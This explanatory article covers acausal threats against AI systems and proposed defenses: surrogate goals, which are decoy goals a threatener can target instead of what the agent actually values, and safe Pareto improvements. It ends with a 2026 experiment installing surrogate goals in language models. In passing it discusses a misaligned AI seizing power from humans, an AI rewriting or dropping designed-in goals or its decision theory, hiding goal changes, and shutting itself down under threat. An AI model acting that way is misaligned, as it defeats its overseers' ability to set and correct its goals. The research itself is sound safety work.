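# Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements as an AI's defenses against acausal threats

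## What an acausal threat is, and how an AI without rivals could face one

An acausal threat is a threat between agents that have no causal contact. Neither can communicate with or physically affect the other, and the threat works only because each can predict the other. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose, and mostly interests researchers who worry about conflict between very advanced AI systems.

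Some of those researchers have proposed two defenses against ordinary threats. An agent with a surrogate goal has adopted an extra goal, whose violation does no harm by the agent's original values, in the hope that threateners will target that goal instead. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, usually by making failed bargaining less destructive. Both ideas came from work on agents that can meet. Whether they would also protect an AI from agents it can never meet matters only if such agents could threaten it.

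Nobody has observed an acausal threat, and the cases for and against them rest entirely on argument. The lack of observations is weak evidence either way, because a distant threatener would carry out its threat where no one here could see it.

### Threats, and the two ways they cost the target

Tobias Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* starts with an example in which Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and cost her $500, and she threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000.

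A threat here is a plan to harm a target unless the target gives something up, where the harm has no other use to the threatener. Alice's plan fits this definition because ruining Bob costs her $500 and earns her nothing. A rival shop that undercuts Bob might hurt him just as badly, but it isn't threatening him, because it gains from the low prices whether or not he gives anything up.

Payoffs alone do not distinguish a threat from a trade, because in both, two parties bargain over a sum that leaves each better off than the worst case. Baumann distinguishes them by the default, which is roughly what each party would have done if it were simply pursuing its own ends. A trade leaves both sides better off than the default, while a threat leaves the target worse off. Baumann admits that the notion is vague. A law that punishes bystanders for failing to help in an emergency is technically extortion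 of a pure egoist, though most people are glad to have it.

Bob loses $1,000 if he pays and $10,000 if he refuses and Alice carries out her threat. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* distinguishes these losses because a surrogate goal addresses only the harm from executed threats and leaves the target paying as before. The distinction matters because executed threats can account for most of a target's expected loss even when the target usually pays. Suppose Alice always presses the button after a refusal, and Bob pays with probability q. Alice expects to gain 1,000q − 500(1 − q) dollars, which is positive when q is above one third. Bob expects to lose 1,000q + 10,000(1 − q) dollars. At q = 0.9, he loses an average of $900 to payments and $1,000 to executed threats.

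Payment moves resources from Bob to Alice, which is bad for Bob and perhaps for the world if Alice is malicious, whereas an executed threat only destroys things. If the target is an AI that has learned to care about what humans care about, the most effective way to hurt it may be to hurt humans. Baumann's example is a threatener that kills people.

### How prediction can link agents that never interact

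Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* adapts a game from Douglas Hofstadter in which twenty people receive the same letter and cannot talk to each other. Each player answers either C, which adds $2 to every other player's payoff, or D, which adds $5 to their own. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by answering D than by answering C. But if all twenty answer D they get $5 each, while if all twenty answer C they get $38 each.

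Now suppose the other nineteen players are exact copies of the first, deciding in identical surroundings. No player's choice causes another's, but a player who chooses C can be sure that the other nineteen will too, because the same reasoning produces all twenty choices.

Decision theories disagree about how to use that fact. An agent that follows causal decision theory counts only what its action causes, so it answers D and collects $5. An agent that follows evidential decision theory also treats its own choice as evidence about what the others will choose. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) writes the causal quantity as E[U | do(a)], the expected payoff if someone intervened to set the action to a, and the evidential quantity as E[U | A = a], the expected payoff given the news that the agent chose a. The two theories can disagree even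 when the players aren't perfect copies. Let x be the chance that another player answers C given that this one does, and y the chance that the other answers C given that this one answers D. To an evidential player, C is worth 38x and D is worth 38y + 5, so it answers C whenever x − y is greater than 5/38, or about 0.13.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the view that an agent should follow the policy that looked best before it learned its present situation. In the letter game an updateless player answers C, just like an evidential one, but the two can differ once the agent has received a threat. Suppose Alice is a decent predictor who wants to threaten only people who would pay, and who always follows through on a refusal. She threatens 95% of payers and, by mistake, 5% of refusers. If Bob receives a threat and is a causal reasoner, he pays, since $1,000 is less than $10,000. If he is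 an evidential reasoner he also pays, because he already knows that Alice has threatened him, so refusing can't be evidence that she didn't. If he is updateless, he compares the policies from before the threat arrived. Payers lose 0.95 × $1,000, or $950 on average, and refusers lose 0.05 × $10,000, or $500. He therefore refuses, and takes the loss if he turns out to be one of Alice's mistakes. (If her error rate for refusers were above 9.5%, he would pay.) More generally, Baumann suggests that an updateless agent might ignore any evidence that makes a threat more credible.

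In an acausal threat, a distant Alice never sends Bob a message, so he has to work out by reasoning alone that someone like her might exist and what she would want. If Bob reasons causally, he can usually ignore the threat, because nothing he does will change what happens where she lives. The exception is when Alice predicts Bob by running a detailed simulation of him. Bob then cannot rule out that he is the simulation, whose answer does cause her decision. A contributor to the discussion of *If we’re in a sim, it’s being used for acausal trade* concludes for this reason that even causal reasoners can trade with agents they never meet, and the same goes for being threatened by them.

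If Bob follows evidential decision theory, his refusal gives him mixed evidence. It is evidence that agents who reason as he does refuse, which makes them poor targets. This suggests that nobody is threatening him. But if somebody is, his refusal is also evidence that the harm is coming. Which consideration is stronger depends on how sure he was of the threat to begin with. An updateless Bob does the same calculation as before, but with guesses in place of Alice's known error rates.

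### Why an AI without rivals may still be a target

A lone AI, meaning one with no rival of comparable power within its reach, seems like the safest possible case. Clifton thinks that a single dominant actor makes conflict less likely, at least once it has achieved dominance, but warns that the full analysis is probably less simple. Almost by definition, a lone AI has no neighbors that could threaten it.

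An agent can care about what happens in places it can't reach. Andrew Critch's *Acausal Normalcy* retells the usual story of acausal trade, the cooperative counterpart of an acausal threat. Civilization A values animal welfare and civilization B values beautiful paperclips. They can't send each other signals, yet A makes some paperclips and B raises some happy animals, each because it predicts that the other will do its part. The trade becomes a threat if B instead plans to fill part of its own region with suffering animals unless A makes paperclips, even though B has no use for the suffering. If A is a lone AI that cares about animal suffering wherever it happens, B can threaten it despite A's supremacy in its own region.

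Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) describes the same mechanism in a discussion of norms and good citizenship. The "cosmic host" is whatever beings dominate at the largest scale, such as galactic civilizations or superintelligences. They could influence a region outside their control by arranging the places they do control according to their models of how agents in that region behave. If those agents care about the arranged places and know that the arrangement depends on their behavior, they have a reason to change how they behave. The mechanism would also allow arrangements that the agents find unpleasant.

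For B to threaten A, A must care about what happens in B's region, and B must want something that A can do in A's region. Oesterheld notes that nobody can benefit agents elsewhere who do not care about this part of the universe, and the same holds for harm. A distant agent therefore has almost nothing to threaten an AI with if the AI cares only about its own region.

Small details in how an AI's values are specified, whether by its designers or through training, can determine whether those values are local in this way. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, observes that two identical agents can have opposed preferences if those preferences contain a pronoun. For example, two nationalists who each back "my country" are at odds if they live in different countries. An AI that wants less suffering *here* and an AI that wants less suffering anywhere might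 behave identically on Earth for centuries, but only the second is open to B's threat. Most people who object to torture don't limit their objection to the reachable universe, so an AI that faithfully adopted human values would probably be open to the threat too.

Local values don't fully protect an AI either, because it could be in a simulation. If it is running on a threatener's computer, the threatener controls everything the AI considers its own region. That is no longer strictly an acausal threat, but the AI can't tell the difference.

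A misaligned AI with no rivals could also face acausal threats, or make them. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), a list of research proposals, includes distant aliens among the parties that a misaligned AI might deal with after seizing power from humans. It gives as one reason for concern that some of those aliens may share human values.

### What an acausal threat needs

Possible exposure is a long way from a working threat. Five things have to hold at once:

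- a threatener exists;
- it can predict the target;
- the target can work out what the threatener demands;
- the target's decision theory makes it respond;
- the threatener gains from a policy of threatening.

Of the conditions for an acausal threat, the existence of a threatener is the easiest to grant, and its importance is the easiest to overrate. Bostrom thinks other civilizations might exist mainly because the universe may be infinite or immensely large, because there may be a multiverse of the kind that some theories of inflation predict, or because we may live in a simulation. He is much less confident about the observable universe, which he thinks is arguably unlikely to contain any others. If the whole universe is open or flat, and also homogeneous and simply connected, it is infinite and contains infinitely many civilizations. But a universe big enough to guarantee a civilization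 that would punish an AI for not making paperclips is also big enough to guarantee one that would punish it for making them. How much these threats matter depends on how common each kind of civilization is and how much it controls, and nobody has any data on that. The contributor who thought causal reasoners could be drawn in also allowed that very few civilizations might trade acausally, because doing so exposes them to threats, but found it hard to see the number falling to zero.

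The threatener must know enough about the target to predict whether it would give in, without ever having observed it. Clifton cites Anni Leskelä's work on fundamental limits to learning about distant agents through simulation. Mutual simulation also leads to a regress, since A must simulate B simulating A, and so on. Critch argues that advanced civilizations would instead reason about each other, because reasoning can resolve this circularity and simulation can't.

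That last claim follows from Payor's Lemma, a theorem of provability logic. Write □x for "x is provable". By the lemma, if one can prove □(□x → x) → x, then one can prove x. To see why, note that x implies □x → x, so a proof of x yields a proof of □x → x, which by the assumption yields x. This argument proves □x → x, and applying the assumption to that proof gives x. Now let x be "every civilization keeps this norm", and suppose every civilization is disposed to keep the norm once it can prove that a proof of everyone's keeping it would be enough to bring it about. Then they all keep it, without any of them having to simulate another.

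That result covers only parties who want to be understood and whose dispositions the others can state exactly. The target of a threat doesn't want to be understood, and searching for proofs about a realistic mind is hopeless in practice. A reader of Critch's post suggests the more plausible method of modeling the whole population coarsely, the way people on Earth predict a great deal about strangers from concepts like "government" and "economy". LessWrong's entry on *acausal trade* uses similar reasoning, that humans know there are other people with goals, constraints and minds like theirs without having met them. Coarse prediction might be good enough to threaten a type of agent, but it would also make more mistakes, which lead to executed threats.

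The target has to infer what an unseen threatener wants without receiving any message. An example can stipulate that the threatener wants paperclips, but a real target would have to pick that demand out of everything an alien might want. A target that can imagine one threatener can also imagine thousands with conflicting demands. Baumann considers a related situation in which several extortionists bid against each other with ever larger threats. He tentatively expects such auctions to work badly for the threateners, since each additional threat makes giving in worse for the target and a blanket refusal more attractive. An AI might also decline to model distant agents in any detail, and so never learn what they want. The difficulty of inferring the demand seems to me about as damaging to theories of acausal threats as any other objection.

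Only some decision theories would lead a target to give in to an acausal threat. A causal reasoner that is confident it isn't a simulation ignores the threat, and an updateless one may refuse on principle. Nobody knows what decision theory a future AI would follow. Clifton lists as an open problem which decision procedures reinforcement learning algorithms implicitly instill, and Forethought treats an AI's decision theory as something developers might be able to influence. Even if a target never gives in, the harm still happens if the threatener wrongly expects it to and follows through when it refuses.

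Once the target has definitely refused, carrying out the threat can only leave the threatener worse off. A causal reasoner would have no motive to do it, and a target that knew this could ignore the threat. A threatener that chooses policies rather than single acts can avoid this problem, because a policy of following through makes its targets give in. But if the target also chooses policies, it is far from clear who wins. Baumann considers the extreme case in which each can simulate the other perfectly. The target might refuse, and the threatener, foreseeing this, might never make the threat. Or the threatener might commit to following through, and the target, foreseeing this, might give in. He finds neither outcome more plausible than the other. The temptation to settle the matter by committing first is known as the commitment race.

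Threateners may have one more reason to hold back. An agent's decision to threaten others is evidence that agents who reason like it do the same, and some of them will be threatening it. Baumann suggests that an updateless agent, which reasons as if it did not yet know whether it would be the threatener or the target, might therefore never threaten anyone, even when it could profit from doing so.

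### Whether the reassurance for humans extends to AI

The best-known acausal threat is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future superintelligence punishes people who foresaw it and did not help create it. It has frightened some people badly. Raemon wrote *Worrying less about acausal extortion* for them on the forum LessWrong. The post reprints a 2014 statement by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed one of the decision theories used in the thought experiment.

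Yudkowsky's first objection is the one above, that following through uses up the superintelligence's resources and gains it nothing. He grants that this isn't decisive, because the same reasoning would force rational agents to betray each other in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a conclusion many decision theorists reject. His second, stronger objection is that the threatener would most like the target to believe the threat and comply without the threatener ever using resources on punishment. To rule out that bluff, the target would need very detailed knowledge of how the threatener reasons, which no human has. Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth, himself included, could get themselves blackmailed this way if they tried, and added that "nobody has actually been bitten by it". He also said he was holding back further obstacles in case somebody found a way round the ones he had named.

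This is persuasive for humans, but the second objection depends on ignorance, which a superintelligence might not have. In the first reply to Raemon's post, the commenter agrees with Yudkowsky about humans but is "pretty worried" about the period after advanced AI exists, aligned or not, because the argument would no longer apply. Yudkowsky himself allowed that two AIs with strong enough knowledge of each other, and a strong motive to cooperate, might overcome the obstacle.

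He then asked why anyone would go to such lengths to give a blackmailer a reason to act, and that question has some force for an AI as well. Raemon guesses that an agent would need something like a planet-sized brain before it could make a specific deal with a simulated AI, and that by then it would probably also know how to find trading partners who don't extort. So an AI may gain the abilities that protect it along with the ones that make it vulnerable. But it could also become good at modeling distant agents some time before it becomes wise about what to do with the results, and the human case gives no evidence about that possibility.

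### Whether norms among distant agents would discourage threats

Critch's post offers a more general reason for calm. Critch argues that dealing one-on-one with a particular distant agent is the wrong way to think about acausal relations. There are presumably a great many such agents, so it is more efficient to ask what they would collectively value or tolerate. Each civilization has some small say in the answer, including by refusing certain kinds of trade. Critch calls this collective an acausal society and thinks its norms would look fairly ordinary, with respect for boundaries prominent among them. Respecting a boundary means making one's approach to others depend on their consent. One of Critch's examples is that alien civilizations should get our consent in some fashion before visiting Earth.

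Critch mentions threats only in passing, as stories about the basilisk, so the step from boundaries to a norm against extortion is an inference. It is a natural one, because a threat is a very clear case of dealing with someone without their consent. Baumann also gives a motive for such a norm. Extortion destroys value on average, so any agent that is unsure whether it will make threats or receive them has an interest in making threats harder.

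One reader asked why distant civilizations would settle on norms at all, when they could merge their values into a single utility function and maximize that. Critch replied that merging leaves the parties vulnerable and already requires boundaries, since one party could exaggerate its preferences beforehand to exploit the merger. The same reader raised what seems the more serious problem. If civilizations like ours usually lose control of their AIs, most of the acausal economy may consist of unaligned AIs that somebody built by accident, and it is very hard to say what they would agree on. Critch does not claim otherwise, and strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey acausal norms. Another reader doubted that simulations would go unused, since the first few might be worth running even if civilizations relied mostly on reasoning. In a late comment, a reader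 said that none of the arguments had moved them, and asked whether a civilization that spent most of its resources on acausal dealings would count as normal.

Enforcement is another weak point. Agents that cannot reach a threatener can punish it only by affecting things it cares about in their own regions, and each would rather leave the punishing to the others. Baumann describes measures against extortion as a public good with this free-rider problem. Bostrom places a cooperative cosmos at one end of a spectrum, with many powerful agents working at cross-purposes at the other. Even a mostly orderly society would contain some threateners that ignore the norm, and a lone AI that cares about suffering everywhere has to take them into account.

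## Surrogate goals: giving an agent a harmless target for threats

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is a research group that tries to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems. According to its *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in 2016, in unpublished work at CLR. Baumann described and named the idea in a blog post the next year. Yudkowsky independently thought of something similar, along with a reason it might not work.

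Suppose Bob has a utility function U, which scores outcomes by how much he wants them. He wants money but wants even more to stay alive, and Alice says she will kill him unless he pays. Baumann suggests that someone in Bob's position change his utility function to U + V, where V is a large penalty for any world that contains a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Alice can then threaten to make the sphere instead, and Bob will take this about as seriously as the threat to kill him. If he refuses to pay and she makes the sphere, he is still alive.

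The sphere is harmless by U, but the new Bob, who has U + V, will mind it as much as the old Bob would have minded dying. The case for the change depends on Bob still having only U when he decides whether to make it. People can't usually change their goals like this, though Baumann wonders whether the fury some people feel at the burning of a flag or holy book works a bit like a surrogate goal for the success of a country or religion. An AI's designers might be able to add such a goal deliberately, and could even build it in from the start.

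### How often the target must give in

Alice will threaten the sphere instead of Bob's life only if that works at least as well for her. So Bob has to give in to a surrogate threat (one against the sphere goal) as readily as he would have given in to a default threat (one against his original goal). In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk calls this property concession equivalence and defines it with a cost ratio, r. A policy is r-concession-equivalent if, for any demand, the target is as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible default threat that would cost the threatener r times as much to carry out. When r is 1, the two threats cost Alice the same, so she has no reason to prefer either. When r is slightly above 1, the surrogate threat costs her slightly less, so she has a small reason to switch.

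By this definition, any policy that responds to threats in this pattern is enough, so Bob doesn't strictly need new values. A surrogate goal is one way to get such a policy.

Suppose Alice demands something from Bob that is worth 10 to each of them. Carrying out her default threat would harm Bob by 40 and Alice by 4. Bob gives in 60% of the time, and Alice carries out the threat whenever he refuses. She expects to gain 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 4 = 4.4, and Bob expects to lose 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 40 = 22, of which 16 comes from executed threats.

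Now Bob adopts the surrogate goal and also gives in to sphere threats 60% of the time. The sphere costs Alice 3.9 to make, so r is about 1.03. She expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 3.9 = 4.44, slightly more than before, so she switches to sphere threats. By his original values, Bob now expects to lose only 6, all of it in concessions.

The surrogate goal does nothing about that 6, though Baumann points out that Bob can combine it with any other defense against extortion.

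Alice's preference for the sphere is fragile, because she can always go back to the default threat and its 4.4. The sphere threat has to work at least 59.7% of the time to beat that. If Bob gives in to it only 59% of the time, perhaps because something in his reasoning still registers that spheres don't matter, Alice expects 4.30 and returns to threatening his life. Bob can buy more slack by choosing a surrogate that is cheaper for her to violate:

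| Threat | Alice's cost to follow through | Alice's expected gain | Bob's expected loss, by U | How often it must work to beat the default threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 4 | 4.4 | 22 | n/a |
| Sphere | 3.9 | 4.44 | 6 | 59.7% |
| Much cheaper sphere | 1 | 5.6 | 6 | 49.1% |

The cheaper sphere leaves a lot of room for error, but it also makes threatening people more attractive. At a cost of 4, Alice profits only from targets who give in more than 29% of the time, and at a cost of 1, that threshold falls to 9%. Still, Bob loses 6 per threat instead of 22, so he is worse off only if he receives more than about 3.7 times as many threats as before.

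He could also keep the costs equal and give in slightly less often to default threats. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, mention this option and its main drawback, that some threateners will ignore the surrogate goal, for instance out of incompetence. If Bob gives in to default threats 55% of the time and Alice threatens him without having heard of the sphere, his expected loss is 23.5, compared with 22 if he had changed nothing.

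They also point out an advantage over paying Alice in advance to leave Bob alone. To set that payment, Bob would have to estimate how often she would otherwise threaten him and how often he would give in. With a surrogate goal, he needs neither estimate. He only has to respond to threats against the sphere as he would have responded to threats against his life, and he keeps the same bargaining position.

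### Keeping the new goal out of the way

An agent that changes its goals usually achieves less of what it originally wanted, because it spends effort on the new ones. Baumann first suggests choosing a surrogate goal about something so rare that this tradeoff never arises. Platinum spheres of exactly that size don't occur naturally, and Bob could make the description even narrower by adding a temperature or an irregular shape.

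Even if this is rare, Bob still expects to lose 16, by his new values, to spheres that Alice makes after he refuses. He therefore has a reason to spend up to 16 on stopping her, perhaps by buying up platinum. Before the change, he had the same reason to hire bodyguards, but they would have protected something he originally cared about.

A dormant surrogate goal avoids most of this. Bob installs a trigger that activates the penalty only once somebody threatens him, and until then he keeps his old utility function. Once active, the penalty covers only spheres that result from a threat. Baumann thinks an agent still following its original goals would have no incentive to remove the trigger.

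The trigger has to distinguish threats from offers of trade, which is difficult when the distinction depends on what each party would otherwise have done. If the trigger misses a threat against the sphere, Bob ignores the threat, and Alice learns to threaten his life instead. If it activates during an ordinary negotiation, Bob makes concessions to protect something worthless. Baumann suggests that teaching machine learning systems to detect threats reliably may be critical to preventing the worst outcomes from AI.

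### Keeping threats off the original goal

The surrogate goal also has to be separate from the original one, so that no single act violates both. If Bob's surrogate goal were to prevent murders, a death threat would target both goals, and he would gain nothing from the surrogate.

Even with separate goals, Alice can threaten both at once. Killing Bob and making the sphere would lower her payoff by 7.9, but the double threat is still better for her than the sphere threat alone if it makes him give in more than about 69% of the time. Baumann's remedy is a penalty that grows without limit as the sphere gets bigger. Alice can then raise the stakes by threatening to make a larger sphere, so she has less reason to add a death threat. This works only if, at every level of stakes she might want, she would lose less by making the sphere than by carrying out an equally frightening death threat. That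 condition seems hard for any one material to meet.

In a reply to a comment on his post, Baumann asks whether the surrogate goal should replace what the agent originally disvalued or be added to it. He suspects that adding is safer, because an agent that had stopped caring about its original goal would respond badly to anyone who threatened that goal by mistake. However, adding leaves the original goal available as a target.

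Some harms also do more than lower the target's utility. In the longer version of *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, a follow-up to the 2017 post, Baumann imagines someone who claims to mind a light tap on the chest more than a punch in the face. A punch may knock the victim out and end the fight, which a tap can't do however much the victim hates it. A punch thrown for that reason isn't strictly a threat, since it has another use to the attacker. But carrying out many real threats would also benefit the attacker directly, and a surrogate can only replace the part whose sole purpose is to hurt.

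### Convincing the threatener

Bob's surrogate goal won't deflect Alice's threats unless she is confident enough that he has it. Suppose she thinks there is a chance b that he adopted the goal, and expects him to ignore sphere threats if he didn't. She then expects a sphere threat to work with probability 0.6b. She needs to be at least 99.5% sure that he adopted the goal before she switches to the 3.9 sphere, but only 82% sure for the much cheaper one. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda gives this as a reason for the cost ratio, which can compensate threateners for the risk of relying on a surrogate goal that isn't perfectly credible.

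Bob could more easily just pretend to care about spheres. If Alice believed him, she would threaten the sphere, and he could refuse without losing anything he cares about. If she saw through it, she would threaten his life. Baumann sets deception aside as a separate strategy. If Bob has really changed but Alice thinks he is pretending, he is no worse off than before, because U is still part of U + V and he responds to death threats as he always did.

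Once Bob has changed, he has a strong motive to hide it, because telling people that he dreads spheres invites sphere threats. Baumann advises announcing the change before making it. Alternatively, a threatener that can run a faithful simulation of an AI could check its goals directly, and an AI that had a surrogate goal from the start would never have had a chance to hide it.

Observers usually learn what an agent values by watching what it does. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that this makes it hard for a surrogate goal to be visible to others without interfering with the agent's other goals. Anyone can tell that Bob wants to live because he eats, sees a doctor, and looks both ways before he crosses the road. A surrogate goal that doesn't interfere with his life produces no such evidence. Bob could waste some resources on sphere prevention to demonstrate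 the goal, but then it would interfere. Baumann would prefer to build AI systems whose goals anyone can inspect.

People making threats often assume that a target cares about what most people care about, without checking the individual. A fighter assumes that a punch in the face will hurt because it hurts everybody, whatever the opponent claims to prefer. Against such threateners, a surrogate goal is nearly useless unless a large part of the population adopts one together. Baumann thinks this may partly explain why we so rarely see surrogate goals in practice.

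If many agents adopt surrogate goals, they face a further problem. Suppose Bob's relatives also want him alive. A death threat then pressures the whole family, while a threat against Bob's private sphere pressures only him, so Alice may prefer the death threat. If the whole family adopts the same sphere, a threat that would have targeted one cousin's business targets the sphere instead and pressures everybody. Baumann proposes mapping original goals to surrogate goals in a way that preserves the distances between them, so that people who share a goal share its surrogate, and people whose goals overlap a little have surrogates that overlap a little. He doesn't see how agents would coordinate on such an arbitrary mapping, particularly if they can't communicate. Each might also do better by picking an unusual surrogate that few threats target.

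### Leaving threats exactly as attractive as before

Baumann calls a change threatener-friendly if it makes threats against the agent more attractive, threatener-hostile if it makes them less so, and threatener-neutral if it does neither. He wants surrogate goals to be as close to neutral as possible.

The objection to threatener-friendly changes is that Bob receives more threats and loses more of his resources to Alice. A hostile change, which might seem better, gives threateners a reason to punish agents who make it, to discourage others. That punishment would target the original goal, because that is all the agent cares about when it considers the change. Baumann admits that this argument isn't conclusive and that hostile moves, such as a commitment never to give in, might still be valuable. He suggests adopting the surrogate goal first, so that any punishment for later hostile moves targets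 the spheres.

A surrogate that is too expensive is useless rather than hostile. If the sphere cost Alice 6, she would expect to gain only 3.6 from threatening it, so she would keep threatening Bob's life.

Neutrality is hard to maintain because the cost of violating each goal can change. Better mining could make platinum cheap, industry could use it all up, and its price may differ between threateners. Baumann would like a surrogate that is separate from the original goal but similar enough that the costs of violating the two rise and fall together. No fixed object is likely to meet both conditions, so he suggests a rule that assigns a surrogate to each set of circumstances.

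Alice may also be the only one who knows her costs. If the sphere would cost her 5, she keeps to the default threat, and Bob can't tell this in advance. If Bob knew her costs, he would need to make only an infinitesimal concession to threateners. Because he doesn't, he has to make the sphere more attractive to be fairly sure of deflecting her, which leaves him in a worse bargaining position. Baumann later modeled this trade-off in *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (2019) and *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019).

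### Why the new agent might change its goals again

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, arrived at the same device from a different concern, the risk of an outcome worse than everyone dying quickly. An AI that contains an exact description of human values also contains a description of what humans would most hate, and an extortionist, or a cosmic ray that flips a plus sign to a minus, could turn one into the other. A seemingly obvious patch is to add a decoy to the AI's utility function, so that the worst possible event is a piece of paper with a particular long, meaningless number written on it. An AI with a flipped sign would then fill the universe with paper, and extortionists would threaten to write the number down.

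Yudkowsky argues that the patch fails because the resulting utility function isn't reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent with that function would want to change it. The AI would notice that the dreadful piece of paper can only come about because its own utility function singles it out, so it would leave the decoy out of the utility function of any successor it builds. Baumann adds that the agent might instead protect its platinum spheres with another surrogate goal.

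The two temptations differ in strength. If Bob minds the sphere exactly as much as death, he expects to lose 22, measured by U + V, with the sphere goal in place. If he deletes the goal, Alice goes back to threatening his life and he still expects to lose 22, so he gains nothing. Deleting it helps him only if he minds the sphere more than what he originally feared, as he would in Yudkowsky's version, where the decoy is the worst thing possible. If the sphere counted as a loss of 50, for example, and Bob still gave in 60% of the time, he would expect to lose 26 with the goal and 22 without it.

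By contrast, he has a reason to replace the surrogate goal however the goals are weighted. By his new values, a new surrogate would cut his expected loss from 22 to 6, for the same reason that the sphere cut it by his old ones. A series of pointless goals is harmless in itself by his original values. But each new goal has to be credible, and a threatener who can't tell which one is current may target his original goal instead.

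Yudkowsky suggests fixing this by choosing a decoy event that would happen at least once if the AI did nothing to prevent it. An AI that stopped caring about the event would let it happen, which is bad by its current values, so it has a reason to keep caring. The penalty must be small enough that the AI puts only a little effort into prevention. A reader of Baumann's post prefers the same solution. It conflicts with Baumann's advice to choose something that never occurs naturally, because preventing real events uses some resources, though few.

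Baumann's own reply is that the agent can fix its new values in place, for instance by caring intrinsically about not changing them. He concedes that this may not be a satisfactory solution but doesn't consider the problem insurmountable, and he isn't sure that the agent would want to delete the goal in the first place, because threateners might punish it for improving its position unfairly. (He also thinks an updateless agent escapes the difficulty, because it never has to modify itself.)

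The reader wasn't persuaded by a rule against modification, because an optimizer that is forbidden one route tends to find the nearest route the rule doesn't cover. An AI that can't edit its dislike of spheres might instead change its decision theory to resist extortion, or shut itself down if it thinks the threat of spheres outweighs its usual reasons for staying in existence. Another reader answered the shutdown worry with a version of neutrality. If spheres are about as hard for a threatener to produce as the things the AI originally feared, the AI would shut itself down under threat only when it would also have done so under its original values.

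Baumann notes that a flat ban on changing the utility function would also rule out changes that turn out to be wise for unrelated reasons. None of this is a worked-out method for making an AI keep a goal it would rather not have.

In a bolder variant, the agent could choose a surrogate goal whose violation would be wonderful by its original values, so that a threatener who followed through would produce something close to utopia. Baumann calls this variant particularly brittle. He also likes Stuart Armstrong's answer to Robert Miles's question of whether any utility function gives good outcomes when an AI maximizes it and no bad ones when an AI minimizes it. Armstrong's function scores one excellent outcome 1, another excellent outcome −1, and everything else 0. Under certain assumptions about which mixtures of outcomes the AI can bring about, flipping the function's sign would make the AI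 pursue the second excellent outcome instead of the first.

Yudkowsky's deeper solution for an early AI is to withhold a full description of human values, especially the part that identifies fates worse than death, instead of using a decoy. An AI without that information can't work out what a threatener should threaten. He intends this for systems that carry out limited tasks, so it wouldn't help an AI that had already learned to care about what humans care about.

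### A test on language models

In April 2026 Oesterheld and colleagues published what they believe is the first experiment on surrogate goals. A language model acts for a user who receives a threat, and it must either give in or refuse. The surrogate goal is to stop the threatener from burning their own money. Burned money is a convenient surrogate target because the amount can exactly match what the default threat would have cost.

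GPT-4 drafted 101 threat scenarios, which the researchers then filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its business directory. The default threat is to spend a stated sum spreading damaging rumors about him if he refuses, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same sum. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

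Oesterheld and colleagues had to adjust the models' ordinary responses to threats before adding a surrogate goal. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which makes concession equivalence trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers guess that this is because, when someone in the training data makes an odd threat, such as baking nine loaves of very salty bread, the target probably does mind. They wrote long instructions telling the models to ignore silly threats and yield to severe, credible ones. The researchers therefore partly created the baseline that the surrogate goal has to reproduce, and the test measures how closely a model copies that baseline, not whether the baseline is sensible.

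They compared four ways of installing the goal:

- a prompt that explains surrogate goals and asks the model to adopt one;
- fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, so that the model answers surrogate threats the way it used to answer default ones;
- a three-step procedure, in which one query detects a surrogate threat, a separate query translates it into the equivalent default threat, and a final query responds to the translation;
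- the three-step procedure with a model fine-tuned for the translation step.

The three steps run in separate conversations because a model that knows the threat is only to burn money may be less inclined to give in, since it can see that its user won't suffer any real harm. The decision query never mentions surrogate goals, so if detection and translation are perfect, the model must respond to the surrogate threat as it would to the default one.

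For each scenario, let p be the chance that the unmodified model gives in to the default threat, and p′ the chance that the modified model gives in to the surrogate threat. Oesterheld and colleagues estimate the average of (p′ − p)² over the scenarios. With 20 samples per scenario, the observed rates would differ by chance even if p and p′ were equal. If both were one half, the average squared gap between the observed rates would be 0.025, equivalent to a difference of about 16 percentage points. They subtract an estimate of this sampling noise, so some of their estimates of the squared error are negative.

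Fine-tuning had the smallest error, the three-step procedure was a close second, and the simple prompt was much worse. That order held across GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, although only GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned. It was trained on 69 of the 101 scenarios and tested on the other 32. GPT-3.5 refused so many translations that its three-step results cover only 55 scenarios. Training GPT-3.5 on its own answers worked better than training it on GPT-4's.

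By their conversion, a squared error of 0.001 means that the model's chance of giving in is off by about 3 percentage points. That is good for a language model, but Bob's margin with the 3.9 sphere was only 0.3 points. To absorb a shortfall of 3 points, he would need a sphere that cost Alice about 3. Squared error also treats giving in too often and too rarely as equally bad, although the first makes the user pay more than before and the second leads the threatener to go back to the default threat.

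The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. The team wrote 1,216 scenarios in which the model could prevent money from burning but nobody was making a threat. Some were tricky, such as a bush fire that "threatens" a house full of cash. Ideally, a model would respond to all of them as it did before it had a surrogate goal. The three-step models deviated by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with a little over 5 for the simple prompt and about 9 for the fine-tuned models. Models given the simple prompt without a chance to reason first deviated by more than 10 points, which the researchers imagine would be unacceptable in most settings.

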